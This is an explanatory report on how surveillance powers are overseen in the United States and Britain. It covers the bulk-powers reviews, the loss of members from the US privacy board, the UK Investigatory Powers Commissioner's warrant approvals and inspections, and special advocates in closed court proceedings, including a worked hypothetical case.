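| Bulk acquisition | Obtain communications data in bulk from telecommunications companies | Proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | Keep and search large sets of personal records | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | Hack into devices or networks on a large scale | Distinct, but not yet proven |

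Anderson could not call the case for bulk hacking proven, apparently because there was no record to judge. GCHQ told him that ministers could have approved all its hacking so far under narrower, targeted warrants. For the powers already in use, he found that alternatives sometimes existed but were often slower, less effective, more expensive, more intrusive or more dangerous. For example, replacing intercepted messages with an informant might put somebody's life at risk. The whole team agreed with his conclusions.

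### Why the answers differed

The reviews reached different conclusions partly because the programmes were different. The NSA could search its telephone records only for counter-terrorism, while the British agencies also used their bulk powers against spies, cyber-attacks, organised crime and child sexual abuse. Bulk interception can also capture what people write and say. In the Board's own examples, message content identified suspects whom call records had not. Intercepted emails exposed Zazi, and internet surveillance of an extremist in Yemen led the FBI to men who had begun planning an attack on the New York Stock Exchange. The NSA was already watching one party in both cases, so they are weak evidence for bulk interception, but they suggest why a review that included message content might reach a more favourable conclusion.

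This does not explain the finding on bulk acquisition, the closest British counterpart to the American programme. The difference in tests probably mattered more there. The Board looked for results that the government could not have obtained otherwise, then asked whether they outweighed the intrusion into the lives of nearly all Americans. It gave the NSA's records little credit when the FBI had found the same telephone number independently. Anderson could count in a power's favour that the alternative would have been slower or more expensive, and he did not have to weigh that benefit against privacy. Both reviews could therefore be right, because a database of calls might save investigators time in many cases and still be too intrusive to keep.

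Anderson also had about five times as many cases to look at as the American review, drawn from three agencies and many kinds of work. The American records may also have been less valuable because the NSA passed its leads to the FBI, which had often obtained the same information itself. MI5 runs its own investigations, so it can search bulk data at the start of an inquiry instead of receiving the results from another agency later.

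### Evidence chosen by the agencies

The obvious objection to both reviews is that the agencies supplied their own success stories. An agency that wants to keep a power will pick its best cases and leave out the searches that found nothing.

This selection makes the Board's negative finding fairly robust, because if the 12 best examples the American agencies could find show little benefit, the cases they left out probably show even less. It calls for more care with Anderson's positive finding. A few good examples are enough to show that a power sometimes produces results that other methods would not, but not how often it does so or how many innocent people's data the agencies search for each success.

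Both reviews took steps to reduce the problem. The Board followed each case from the first lead to the arrest and asked at what point the telephone records had mattered. It also considered attacks that the programme had failed to predict, which the agencies had no reason to publicise. Anderson's best safeguards were reading internal documents and questioning officials about alternatives. He also examined cases beyond those in the government's published argument for the powers, although the agencies had selected these additional cases too.

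A more demanding test would let the reviewer choose the cases. The reviewer could list every serious plot over several years and find out what first revealed each one, or take a random sample of searches and record what came of them. Either method would count failures as well as successes. In her dissent, Cook made a related suggestion that the agencies develop and regularly apply measures of how useful each programme is. She observed that governments, journalists and the public tend to ask only whether a programme has stopped an attack.

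### What an uncleared reader can check

Readers can check a good part of the American report. The Board described four of its 12 cases at length, with names and dates, and those cases had led to prosecutions. Its account of the subway plot cites trial testimony that readers can look up. The report gives only short summaries of the other eight cases. The agencies checked drafts of the factual passages on the programme's effectiveness, without seeing the conclusions, and officials reviewed the text for secrets. The Board said that none of the resulting changes affected its analysis or recommendations. The published dissents are a further check, since two members who had the same access and wanted to keep the programme had a strong reason to point out any success the majority had missed.

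Anderson's report looks more open at first. In *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), a note on his website, Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote that the government had published the report unaltered, with no redactions and no confidential annex. The report appeared on 19 August 2016, 12 days after he delivered it. Its annexes contain case studies for each power and a statement from each agency about how useful the powers are.

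But the intelligence reports behind the case studies stayed secret. Although officials did not redact the finished text, readers cannot check the case studies against the files. They have to rely on Anderson's judgement and on a small team that included a former senior GCHQ official. The team's unanimity is reassuring, but it would be more so if rival parties had chosen the members.

### What followed

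The British government used the review to defend its bill. In a government statement (UK government, 2016), the Prime Minister, Theresa May, said that Anderson had received "unfettered and unprecedented access" and that the powers were often the only means of protecting the public from the most serious threats. Anderson's summary was more measured, as he had found that alternatives sometimes existed but were often worse. Parliament passed the bill later that year with all four powers and adopted his only recommendation, a panel of independent technical experts. He reviewed the resulting Act in 2023.

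In the United States, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, and the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records ended that November. The telephone companies kept the records, and the government could request them under a new system. The Board's report was only one of several pressures for this change. A federal judge had ruled in December 2013 that the programme was probably unconstitutional, and by the time the Board reported, President Obama already wanted an alternative that kept the data outside the government.

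The Board tested the agencies' claims thoroughly and found the programme's weaknesses, but only after a leaker had told senators and the public what to ask about. It had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only days before the first article based on Snowden's documents appeared. By then the telephone programme had run for more than a decade.

### The Board loses its members

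The Board's design gave its 2014 report much of its authority. Under its statute, the President appoints five members to staggered six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The same design makes the Board easy to disable, because it cannot act as a board without a quorum of three members. It had already lost its quorum before the removals of 2025. According to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), members hurried to finish several classified reports in early 2017 before departures left the Board without one.

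In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. One seat was already vacant, so Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only remaining member. Franklin's term was due to end that week, according to WLS-AM, but LeBlanc had three years left (Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025)). LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the Board could not conduct board-level business without a quorum. It kept its staff, and Williams said that work on a smaller scale would continue.

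LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removals were illegal and void (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended his order while the government appealed, so the two did not get their seats back. The government argued that Congress had written no clear protection against removal into the Board's statute (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025). In October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which is about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

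The Supreme Court ruled for the President in 2026. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarises the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. LeBlanc and Felten might still argue that a board that only investigates and advises differs from an agency that regulates companies, but their case is now much harder to make.

In April 2026 the Board issued a staff report that supported the surveillance powers in Section 702. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, who said that Trump had illegally fired members and that the only one left was a former Trump appointee. A spokesperson replied that professional staff had produced the report under rules the Board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. The rules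 do predate the removals, and the staff may have done careful work, but a board with one member cannot show readers where members from two parties agree and disagree, as the five-member Board did in 2014.

The litigation was still going on in late 2026. On 13 November, James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the appeals court should side with the removed members. Four days later, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that a panel was considering the removal of members from two little-known government boards. This board was very probably one of them.

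## The Investigatory Powers Commissioner

President Trump disabled the American privacy board by removing three of its members. A British prime minister would find it harder to remove the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who supervises how British authorities use their secret powers. The Prime Minister appoints the Commissioner on the recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the heads of the judiciary. But except in a few cases, such as a prison sentence, the Prime Minister can dismiss a commissioner mid-term only if both Houses of Parliament agree.

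The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the post to replace three separate commissioners. Sir Adrian Fulford held it first. Sir Brian Leveson followed in October 2019 and began a third three-year term on 20 October 2025, according to the government's notice *Investigatory Powers Commissioner Reappointment*. The Prime Minister decides on each renewal, which could make a commissioner who wants to stay reluctant to quarrel with the government. But Leveson had retired as a judge before he took the job, so he does not need ministers' goodwill to advance a judicial career.

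The Commissioner oversees more than 600 public authorities. MI5, MI6, GCHQ and the police use the most intrusive powers, but the list in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) also includes every prison and local council, the Gambling Commission and the BBC.

### Judges, inspectors and money

IPCO's inspectors examine operations that its own Judicial Commissioners approved. This helps the judges learn where earlier applications went wrong, but it may make the office slower to conclude that a judge should have refused a warrant. Since a merger in March 2024, IPCO has also employed the officials who decide most requests for communications data.

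A Technology Advisory Panel advises the Commissioner on how technology is changing and how agencies could use their powers with less intrusion into privacy. Its members come from universities, government and industry, and Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, chaired it in 2024. That year, panel members joined inspections of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. They also helped IPCO define which artificial intelligence tools its inspectors should examine, such as software that analyses intercepted data or helps to write warrant applications.

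The Home Secretary sets IPCO's budget, even though she signs many of the warrants that the judges review. For 2025–26 she allocated £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. In October 2024 IPCO had already reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13, and each judge's commitment from 90 days a year to 80, which cut the total from 1,350 judge-days a year to 1,040. IPCO said the service would not suffer.

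Meanwhile, IPCO's work has grown. The number of applications for communications data it received from authorities rose from about 226,000 in 2020 to 329,000 in 2024. Since 2017, Parliament and ministers have also given the Commissioner new duties without new money. These include overseeing informants who commit crimes and how GCHQ decides whether to disclose software flaws. Leveson warned in July 2025 that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower answers to the police.

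### One warrant through the double lock

Suppose again that MI5 wants to read the messages of a man it suspects of planning an attack. An officer writes an application that explains what MI5 knows about him, what it hopes to learn and who else's privacy it may invade. If MI5 is likely to pick up his conversations with a lawyer, the application has to address that too.

The Home Secretary considers the application first. She may issue the warrant only if she believes that it is necessary for a purpose such as national security and that the intrusion is proportionate to what MI5 wants to achieve. She then sends her decision to a Judicial Commissioner.

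Under the Act, the judge must review the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality by "the same principles" that a court would apply in judicial review, the procedure for testing whether an official decision is lawful. The judge must also take enough care to meet the Act's general duties on privacy. While Parliament was debating the bill, critics feared that under this test a judge could refuse approval only if the minister had acted irrationally. IPCO rejected that reading in its 2018 guidance because such a weak check would not be an independent safeguard. Judges therefore consider whether the intrusion is justified, although they usually give weight to the minister's view of how serious a threat is.

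The judge can ask MI5 for more information and consult IPCO's lawyers, inspectors or technology panel, but nobody argues for the suspect. If the judge approves, the warrant takes effect and lasts up to six months, after which MI5 needs both approvals again. A judge who refuses must give written reasons. The Home Secretary can then drop the matter, let MI5 write a better application or ask the Commissioner to decide instead. The Act provides no appeal against the Commissioner's decision, so there is no appeal at all if the Commissioner personally made the original refusal. The suspect can't appeal against an approval because he doesn't know about it.

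In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant at once, so interception or hacking can begin before a judge has reviewed it. The judge has until the end of the third working day after the day of issue. If the judge refuses, MI5 must stop, and the judge may order it to destroy what it has collected. In 2024, 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 targeted hacking warrants (nearly one in five).

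Some secret powers fall outside the double lock. In 2024 ministers acting alone approved 436 warrants for the agencies to interfere with property and 92 authorisations for MI6 and GCHQ to do things abroad that British law would otherwise forbid. Agencies and police forces approve their own use of informants, although they must notify a Judicial Commissioner when they permit an informant to commit a crime.

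### Thirteen refusals

IPCO published figures for every kind of decision that a Judicial Commissioner could refuse in 2024. The main groups were as follows.

| What the authority wanted | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hack a target's devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Bug a home or private vehicle | 515 | 0 |
| Use a bulk power | 239 | 1 |
| Examine a target's material within bulk data | 209 | 0 |
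| Keep material covered by a lawyer's duty of confidence | 144 | 3 |
| Identify a journalist's source from communications data | 13 | 0 |

The judges refused 13 of 7,215 applications, or about one in 555. We can't tell from this rate whether they approve whatever ministers send them or whether agency officers write careful applications because they know a judge will read them. Either would produce a low refusal rate.

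The number of refusals understates how much scrutiny applications receive. In 93 cases the judges went back to the authority with questions, and in most of those it then supplied enough information or revised the application. The officials who handle requests for communications data rejected only 65 applications in 2024 but returned 29,129 for more work, about 9% of their decisions, most commonly because the applicant had not shown why the data was necessary.

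These figures still don't show whether the judges are strict enough. The decisions average about seven for each of the 1,040 judge-days now available, and the judges also spend time on inspections and other reviews. This pace doesn't prove haste, because many renewals may be simple. A blind test would be more informative. A second judge could decide a sample of old applications without knowing the first judge's decision, and IPCO could publish how often the two disagreed.

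### Inspections and the power to demand documents

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement bodies and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Inspectors normally choose which files to read from the inspected body's records of its warrants and authorisations. They also interview staff. IPCO was building a system that would let judges flag warrants they had doubts about, so that inspectors could examine them later.

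Inspectors choose the files, so an agency can't show them only its best cases. That risk weakened the evidence in the two reviews of bulk surveillance. But inspectors can't choose a file that is missing from the records, so they partly depend on insiders to report problems. The Act lets current and former staff take concerns straight to the Commissioner. Only three people made new disclosures in 2024. Leveson found the first unsubstantiated, and the second contained too little information to investigate. IPCO was still looking into the third when it reported.

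Section 235 of the Act obliges people who work for these authorities to give the Commissioner the documents, information and help he needs, a power the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation lacks. Leveson needed this power in 2024. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, inspectors had noticed that some applications for secret activity abroad cited documents the inspectors had not seen. The Foreign Office refused to hand over the documents. On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary confirmed the refusal and argued that the documents fell outside the Commissioner's remit.

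No authority had previously refused IPCO a document. Leveson sent the next Foreign Secretary his own legal analysis and a formal demand, and received the papers in September. The refusal is useful evidence in the dispute between Jonathan Hall and James Renwick over whether a reviewer needs powers of compulsion, because it came from a department that was normally open. A new minister might have handed the papers over without a formal demand, but Leveson did not have to rely on that. The inspectors were also lucky that the applications mentioned the documents.

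Leveson used the same section to settle an argument with MI5. Under an agreement with the United States, British authorities can obtain messages directly from American companies. Ordinary interception collects what a person sends over the next six months, but an American company may hand over messages going back several years. Leveson thought MI5 was paying too little attention to this difference. MI5 answered that the judge had to consider only the choice of target, not each account. Leveson disagreed and required every authority to state what period of stored data it wanted, so that the judges could consider it.

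Getting an agency to correct a known fault can take much longer. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their records of laptops, memory sticks and similar devices. Neither could account for a considerable number of them. Some of the missing devices might have held TOP SECRET material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. The report on 2025 showed that the problem remained. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that GCHQ estimated its losses "in the thousands" and that IPCO was disappointed by how long the investigation had taken. GCHQ called the losses a record-keeping problem and said it had acted on every recommendation.

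Sometimes the government responds to a breach by changing the rule. A code of practice discouraged agencies from inviting telecommunications companies to volunteer customers' data under exemptions in data protection law. MI5 and GCHQ made arrangements with such companies anyway, and argued that customers could expect this because published Acts set out the agencies' powers. Leveson called the argument "wholly unrealistic" and found that both agencies had failed to take proper account of the code. But he accepted that following the rule strictly would be unworkable, and the government left the rule out of the new code that took effect in June 2025.

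### MI5's unlawful data handling

The most serious failure in the office's early years concerned how MI5 handled information after collecting it. The law requires MI5 to limit who can see and copy material obtained under a warrant, and to destroy it once there is no proper reason to keep it. Ministers and judges approve warrants on the understanding that these safeguards are in place. MI5 could not be sure they were in place in one part of its computer systems, because it did not fully know what data was there, who had copied it or whether anyone was deleting it on time.

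Fulford learned of this in February 2019 because MI5 told him. Senior people at MI5 had known of serious risks since at least January 2018. In the meantime, the judges had kept approving warrants, relying on MI5's assurances about how it would handle what it collected.

Fulford sent inspectors to MI5 in March, and in April he gave the other Judicial Commissioners a written decision on whether they could keep approving its warrants. He found that MI5 had handled data unlawfully and that its assurances to the judges had been wrong. He let approvals continue because MI5 was introducing new safeguards, but he described MI5 as being, in effect, in "special measures" and said it would have to satisfy his office to a higher standard than usual. Stopping all new warrants would have protected people's data but also halted investigations into possible attacks. An agency will know that an overseer can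 hardly use a sanction that severe.

In May 2019 the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, told Parliament that MI5 had reported compliance risks, but he gave few details. Fulford's much harsher findings became public the following month, through documents that the government had to disclose in a court challenge by Liberty.

Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International, then took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In January 2023 the Tribunal found that there had been serious failings at MI5 since late 2014, that MI5 had held data unlawfully, and that it should have told ministers and its overseers much earlier. Home Secretaries had also acted unlawfully, because they kept issuing warrants without adequately investigating signs of trouble. The Tribunal declared this conduct unlawful but did not quash the warrants.

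Neither the double lock nor routine inspection had revealed the problem. A judge who reads an application can test its reasoning but must take most of its factual claims on trust, including a promise about a computer system. Inspectors are better placed to test such a promise, but they need to know that the system exists and have the technical skill to examine it. MI5 eventually disclosed the failure itself, years late. Reliance on MI5's honesty also harmed the Commissioner in the Agent X case, in which the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled him, according to Starmer (2025), in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*.

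### Who learns of an error

Authorities themselves report most of the errors IPCO hears about. The intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222 the year before. The increase doesn't necessarily mean they were behaving worse. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets rose from 43 to 113 after it began to check more closely the reasons staff entered before a search, and most of the new errors were mistyped names or numbers. MI5 also discovered that it had failed to cut off access to a covert camera when the authorisation ended. It searched for similar cases and found ten more.

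The person affected seldom hears about an error. Section 231 requires the Commissioner to tell them only if the error was serious, meaning it caused them significant prejudice or harm, and if telling them is in the public interest. A breach of human rights does not by itself make an error serious. The Commissioner must first invite the authority to comment, and must weigh any damage that telling the person would do to national security or the fight against serious crime. If he tells the person, he must also explain their right to go to the Tribunal.

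No error met this standard in 2024. IPCO investigated nine possible cases, all involving communications data. In one, police investigating child grooming relied on an incomplete internet address and questioned the occupants of a house with no connection to the crime. In another, someone wrote down one wrong digit of a suicidal caller's phone number, so officers went to the wrong home. Leveson decided that nobody had suffered significant harm. The occupants questioned about child grooming might well disagree, but they have no part in the decision.

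The report on 2025 recorded 346,998 authorisations for communications data and, across the powers it covered, four serious errors (EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026)). The lawyer Graham Smith has long warned against dividing figures like these to conclude that the system almost never hurts anyone. In *The other side of communications data*, Smith (2014) uses the official reports to keep a running count of the times when a mistake with such data led to something like an arrest, a search or a false accusation. By November 2026 he had counted 89 since 2008, including 21 in 2017 alone. The annual count has mostly been lower since 2018, when police and IPCO's inspectors introduced a strategy for reducing errors, although 2025 was worse than the four years before it.

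The legal definition also leaves out some people who are harmed. It covers mistakes by public authorities but not by telecommunications companies, which were responsible for 360 of the 1,730 reportable communications data errors in 2024. It also doesn't clearly cover cases where intelligence is wrong but nobody broke a rule. Martin describes how an unusual internet application caused one of GCHQ's methods for finding unknown suspects to give wrong results. As a result, officers stopped people at ports or airports five times, detained them and copied the contents of their devices. IPCO called the effect on them regrettable but said GCHQ could not have foreseen it.

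### What the Prime Minister may leave out

Section 234 requires the Commissioner to report to the Prime Minister after each calendar year. The Prime Minister must publish the report and lay it before Parliament, but may first remove any part whose publication would be contrary to the public interest or would harm national security, the prevention of serious crime, the economy or the work of the authorities under review. The Prime Minister must consult the Commissioner about cuts but does not need his agreement. The Prime Minister must also tell Parliament whether anything has been removed, but need not say what.

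This gives the government more control than it has over the terrorism reviewer's annual report. In practice IPCO resolves most disagreements about secrecy earlier, when officials check the draft. In previous years Leveson also sent the Prime Minister a separate letter on matters too sensitive to publish. He said he did not need one for 2024, because the main report covered everything.

Readers must still take some passages of the open report largely on trust. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny the existence of any notices ordering telecommunications companies to act for national security, but said it was satisfied that the agencies had suitable policies for handling them. It said more about a related power to issue notices requiring companies to keep the technical ability to hand over data. After the Tribunal made public Apple's challenge to the use of this power, IPCO welcomed the openness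 but criticised people who called such access a "backdoor". A Judicial Commissioner must approve these notices, so IPCO was defending a power that its own judges help to control. Its explanation may be right, but sceptics have some reason to want it from somebody else.

The reports also appear late. The dates below come from IPCO's *Annual Reports*, except that Martin gives the last one.

| Year covered | Published | Days after the year ended |
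|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 31 January 2019 | 396 |
| 2018 | 5 March 2020 | 430 |
| 2019 | 15 December 2020 | 350 |
| 2020 | 6 January 2022 | 371 |
| 2021 | 20 March 2023 | 444 |
| 2022 | 26 March 2024 | 451 |
| 2023 | 22 May 2025 | 508 |
| 2024 | 16 December 2025 | 350 |
| 2025 | 29 October 2026 | 302 |

The average is 400 days, or about 13 months, and more than two years passed between January 2023 and the publication of the report covering it. Part of the delay comes from collecting figures from hundreds of authorities and writing the report. IPCO reorganised the report on 2024 by theme partly to finish it sooner, and the last two reports have been quicker. But Leveson delivered the report on 2024 on 24 July 2025, after officials had checked it for secrets, and the Prime Minister published it 145 days later. The Agent X report needed the same decision from the Prime Minister and came out within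 eight days, so the government can evidently move fast when Parliament and the courts are waiting.

### The 2023 review and the 2024 Act

In 2023 the Home Secretary asked David Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, to review the 2016 Act. He supported targeted changes, including lighter rules for some bulk personal datasets. Parliament passed most of his recommendations in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, most of which came into force that October.

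The Act created a simpler procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judge can approve a whole category of them, and an agency may then add datasets that fit. When the agencies showed IPCO some draft categories, it had concerns about the definitions. It also questioned a suggestion in a draft government code that privacy expectations might be lower when an agency uses data to build and test machine learning models. IPCO accepted that the intended use matters, but pointed out that some models could make the intrusion worse.

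A second new procedure applies the double lock when agencies search datasets that other organisations hold. IPCO expected these searches to be difficult to inspect, because an agency may not want to leave a record of who it was looking for on another organisation's computer, and an inspector has little to check without one.

Other changes strengthened oversight. The Commissioner can now formally appoint up to two deputies. Telecommunications companies must report certain data breaches to him, and notices to those companies must be renewed every two years, so a judge will look at them again. But freedom of information law now treats IPCO like the intelligence agencies, so the public has no right to request material that comes from IPCO or relates to it. Leveson, the present commissioner, said he would remain as open as he could, but a later commissioner could decide differently.

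The Act did not close a gap that Leveson had identified in the rules on foreign intelligence. GCHQ receives reports from partner agencies, including those of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and some contain confidential exchanges with a lawyer. If GCHQ had obtained the same material under its own warrant, it would have had to notify a Judicial Commissioner or ask for approval. The Commissioner has no statutory authority over such material when it comes from a partner. GCHQ has chosen to refer it to a judge anyway. Leveson has asked the government to make this practice law, because GCHQ could stop it at any time.

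## Special advocates in closed court proceedings

In court cases that depend on secret evidence, a special advocate often argues for the person who is not allowed to see it, whereas nobody argues for the suspect when a Judicial Commissioner considers a warrant. Unlike a reviewer or commissioner, the advocate has to oppose the state's case and publishes nothing, so outsiders can judge the advocate's work only from what the court makes public.

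### From deportation to damages

Britain adopted special advocates after losing a case in Strasbourg. In 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, to India on national security grounds. Chahal feared torture there. He appeared without a lawyer before a panel of advisers, which told him little about the evidence and whose advice the minister could ignore. He spent six years in detention. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that neither the panel nor the English courts, which had not seen the secret evidence, had given him an effective review. The judges pointed to Canada, where they understood that a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses on behalf of a person excluded from the hearing.

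Parliament responded with the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997, which created a tribunal for such appeals and let the Law Officers, the government's senior lawyers, appoint special advocates to appear before it. Later Acts extended closed material procedures to detention without trial, control orders and other counter-terrorism measures.

Some of the first people to have special advocates did not trust them. Chamberlain (2026) recounts in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* that the Law Officers who chose the advocates also advised the ministers who were detaining the suspects, and that some detainees refused to take part. A parliamentary committee recommended in 2005 that the excluded person should choose from a list of cleared lawyers, and this has been almost universal practice since. In 2006 the government set up a Special Advocates' Support Office. Its staff work for the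 Government Legal Department, which defends ministers in court, but they are supposed to act independently of the department's other lawyers.

The next extension began when former Guantánamo detainees sued MI5, MI6 and others for alleged complicity in their mistreatment. The government wanted to defend itself with secret evidence. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not adopt a closed procedure in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. By then the government had settled the claims. The Justice and Security Act 2013 later allowed closed procedures in civil cases in the High Court and the courts above it.

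### One claim from start to finish

Suppose that police abroad detained and beat an engineer named Adam. He believes that MI6 wrongly told them he was helping terrorists, and he sues the British government for damages. In public, the government will neither confirm nor deny that MI6 shared any information. Its defence relies on a secret intelligence report that Adam met a bomb-maker in Marseille on 3 March.

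A minister applies to the High Court for a declaration that allows a closed procedure. The judge must first be satisfied that the minister has considered the older alternative, public interest immunity, which would keep the sensitive material out of the case altogether. The Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* summarises the two remaining conditions: the government would have to disclose sensitive material without the declaration, and the closed procedure must serve the fair and effective administration of justice.

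The minister also notifies the Attorney General, who appoints a special advocate. Adam picks a barrister from the list, but the government first runs a "taint check" to see whether the barrister learned secrets in earlier closed cases that they might accidentally reveal in conversation with Adam. The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) says every appointment requires this check, even a barrister's first.

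The advocate then meets Adam and his ordinary lawyers, who are called his open representatives. They can talk freely because the advocate has not yet seen anything secret. But Adam does not know what the government will say about him, so he has to guess what might help. He describes his work, his friends and his travels. He doesn't mention that his sister got married in Leeds on 3 March, because he has no reason to think that day matters.

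Next the government serves the secret material on the advocate. Staff from the support office may deliver it to a safe in the advocate's chambers, along with a secure computer for notes. From then on, Adam's lawyers can still write to the advocate, but without permission the advocate can do little more than acknowledge the letter. To ask Adam where he was on 3 March, the advocate must apply to the court, or get the government's lawyers to agree under a 2016 arrangement. Either way, officials check the message for secrets, and they may object that Adam would know from the date alone who had informed on him.

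The advocate therefore tries to get more of the evidence disclosed to Adam. The advocate and the government go through the documents, and the judge rules where they disagree. If disclosing a passage would damage national security, the Act requires the judge to let the government withhold it. Under public interest immunity, by contrast, a judge weighs that damage against the needs of justice. The judge must also consider ordering a gist, a summary that is safe to give Adam. If the judge orders disclosure and the government still refuses, the judge can stop it from relying on the material or make it concede the point.

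How the government words the gist may decide the case. If it tells Adam only that he "associated with extremists", he can only deny it. If it tells him that he met a terrorist in France in early March, he can produce his wedding photographs and bank records. The rules on this stage are still developing. In *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), the High Court had to decide what test to apply when special advocates ask for closed material to move into the open case.

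At the trial, Adam gives evidence in open court and then leaves with his lawyers. In the closed part, the advocate questions an MI6 officer about how reliable the source was and whether anyone checked the report. The advocate may also call witnesses, but it is hard to find one who knows the facts and is allowed to hear the secrets.

At the end of the case, the judge writes an open judgment and a closed one. Adam may learn only that he has lost, because the reasons are in the closed judgment, which he cannot read. He may also win because the advocate exposed a weakness in the secret evidence, and never learn what the weakness was.

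The Investigatory Powers Tribunal uses a variation on this arrangement. In Apple's challenge to the government's powers over telecommunications companies, the Tribunal held an open hearing, a private one without the campaign groups that had also sued, and a closed one without the groups or Apple (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The Tribunal's barrister argued in support of whoever was absent. This role is similar to a special advocate's, but the barrister takes directions from the Tribunal and does not act for a party.

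### The least a person must be told

In 2009 two judgments set a minimum for disclosure. The first, *A v United Kingdom*, concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a special advocate could partly make up for secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

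The court applied this test to each detainee. Some knew that the government accused them of buying particular equipment or meeting named suspects at particular times and places, and that was enough to give them a fair chance to challenge their detention. Others knew that large sums had passed through their bank accounts, but the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was closed, so they could not answer the most important part of the allegation. The court found that four of the detainees had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention.

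A few months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the same rule to control orders. The government must tell a suspect the essence of the allegations, however strong the secret evidence is, but it need not disclose the details or the sources. Lord Hoffmann followed the European court's ruling reluctantly because he thought it was wrong. The government then had to choose between telling a suspect more and giving up the order, and in AF's case it revoked the order.

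The minimum does not apply in every case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer lost his security clearance after police arrested relatives of his in a terrorism investigation. The Supreme Court held that he had no absolute right to a gist in his discrimination claim, since the case did not concern his liberty. People fighting deportation also lack this guarantee, because European case law does not treat deportation decisions as disputes about civil rights. Somebody in Chahal's position today would therefore have a special advocate but might learn less about the allegations than a suspect whom the government wanted to confine to one town.

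Adam can't count on the minimum either. The 2013 Act preserves the right to a fair trial, but its requirements depend on what is at stake, and a claim for money is less like detention than a control order is.

### What the courts use it for

The government must report to Parliament each year on closed procedures under the 2013 Act. The figures below come from two Ministry of Justice reports. *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026), published in February, covers the year to June 2024, and the next report, published in June, covers the following year.

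| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for a declaration | 38 | 13 |
| Declarations made | 28 | 16 |
| Declarations revoked | 0 | 0 |
| Closed judgments deciding the case | 2 | 5 |
| Open judgments deciding the case | 3 | 6 |

These numbers exclude the immigration commission, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and other bodies with their own closed procedures. They also don't show a success rate, because some declarations were made on applications from earlier years and some cases end before the judge decides. Ministers made 50 of the 51 applications, and the police in Northern Ireland made the other.

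Of the 13 applications in the year to June 2025, 11 concerned the relocation of Afghans to Britain, and most of those were challenges to decisions under a scheme for people who had worked with British forces. The other two concerned a damages claim and a company's challenge to an order under investment law. These subjects are surprising because the government, when it promoted the Act, mostly talked about grave accusations against the intelligence agencies.

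Damages claims that do use the procedure can take many years. In January 2016 the police in Northern Ireland applied for a closed procedure in two linked claims for wrongful arrest, which the court dismissed in spring 2025. In another group of cases, 32 people sued over crimes, including murder, that they linked to an alleged state informant inside the IRA. The authorities applied for a closed procedure in 2016, the court made the declarations in 2022, and the claims were still going on in June 2025.

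### A fairer trial or a more respectable unfairness

Supporters of the procedure compare it with public interest immunity, which would remove the secret report from Adam's case. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets out the government's reasoning. If the report is the whole defence, the government cannot defend itself and has to pay Adam even if his claim is false. The public then assumes MI6 was guilty, and no judge rules on whether it was.

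Excluding secret evidence can hurt claimants too. If the files show that MI6 knew the report was unreliable, immunity would hide that from the judge as well as from Adam. A closed procedure at least puts the files in front of a judge and an advocate who is looking for such evidence. One claimant's solicitor evidently saw an advantage in this and applied for a closed procedure in 2021, in a case about loyalist weapons smuggling. Anderson's reading of the secret cases in 2012 also supported the government on this point.

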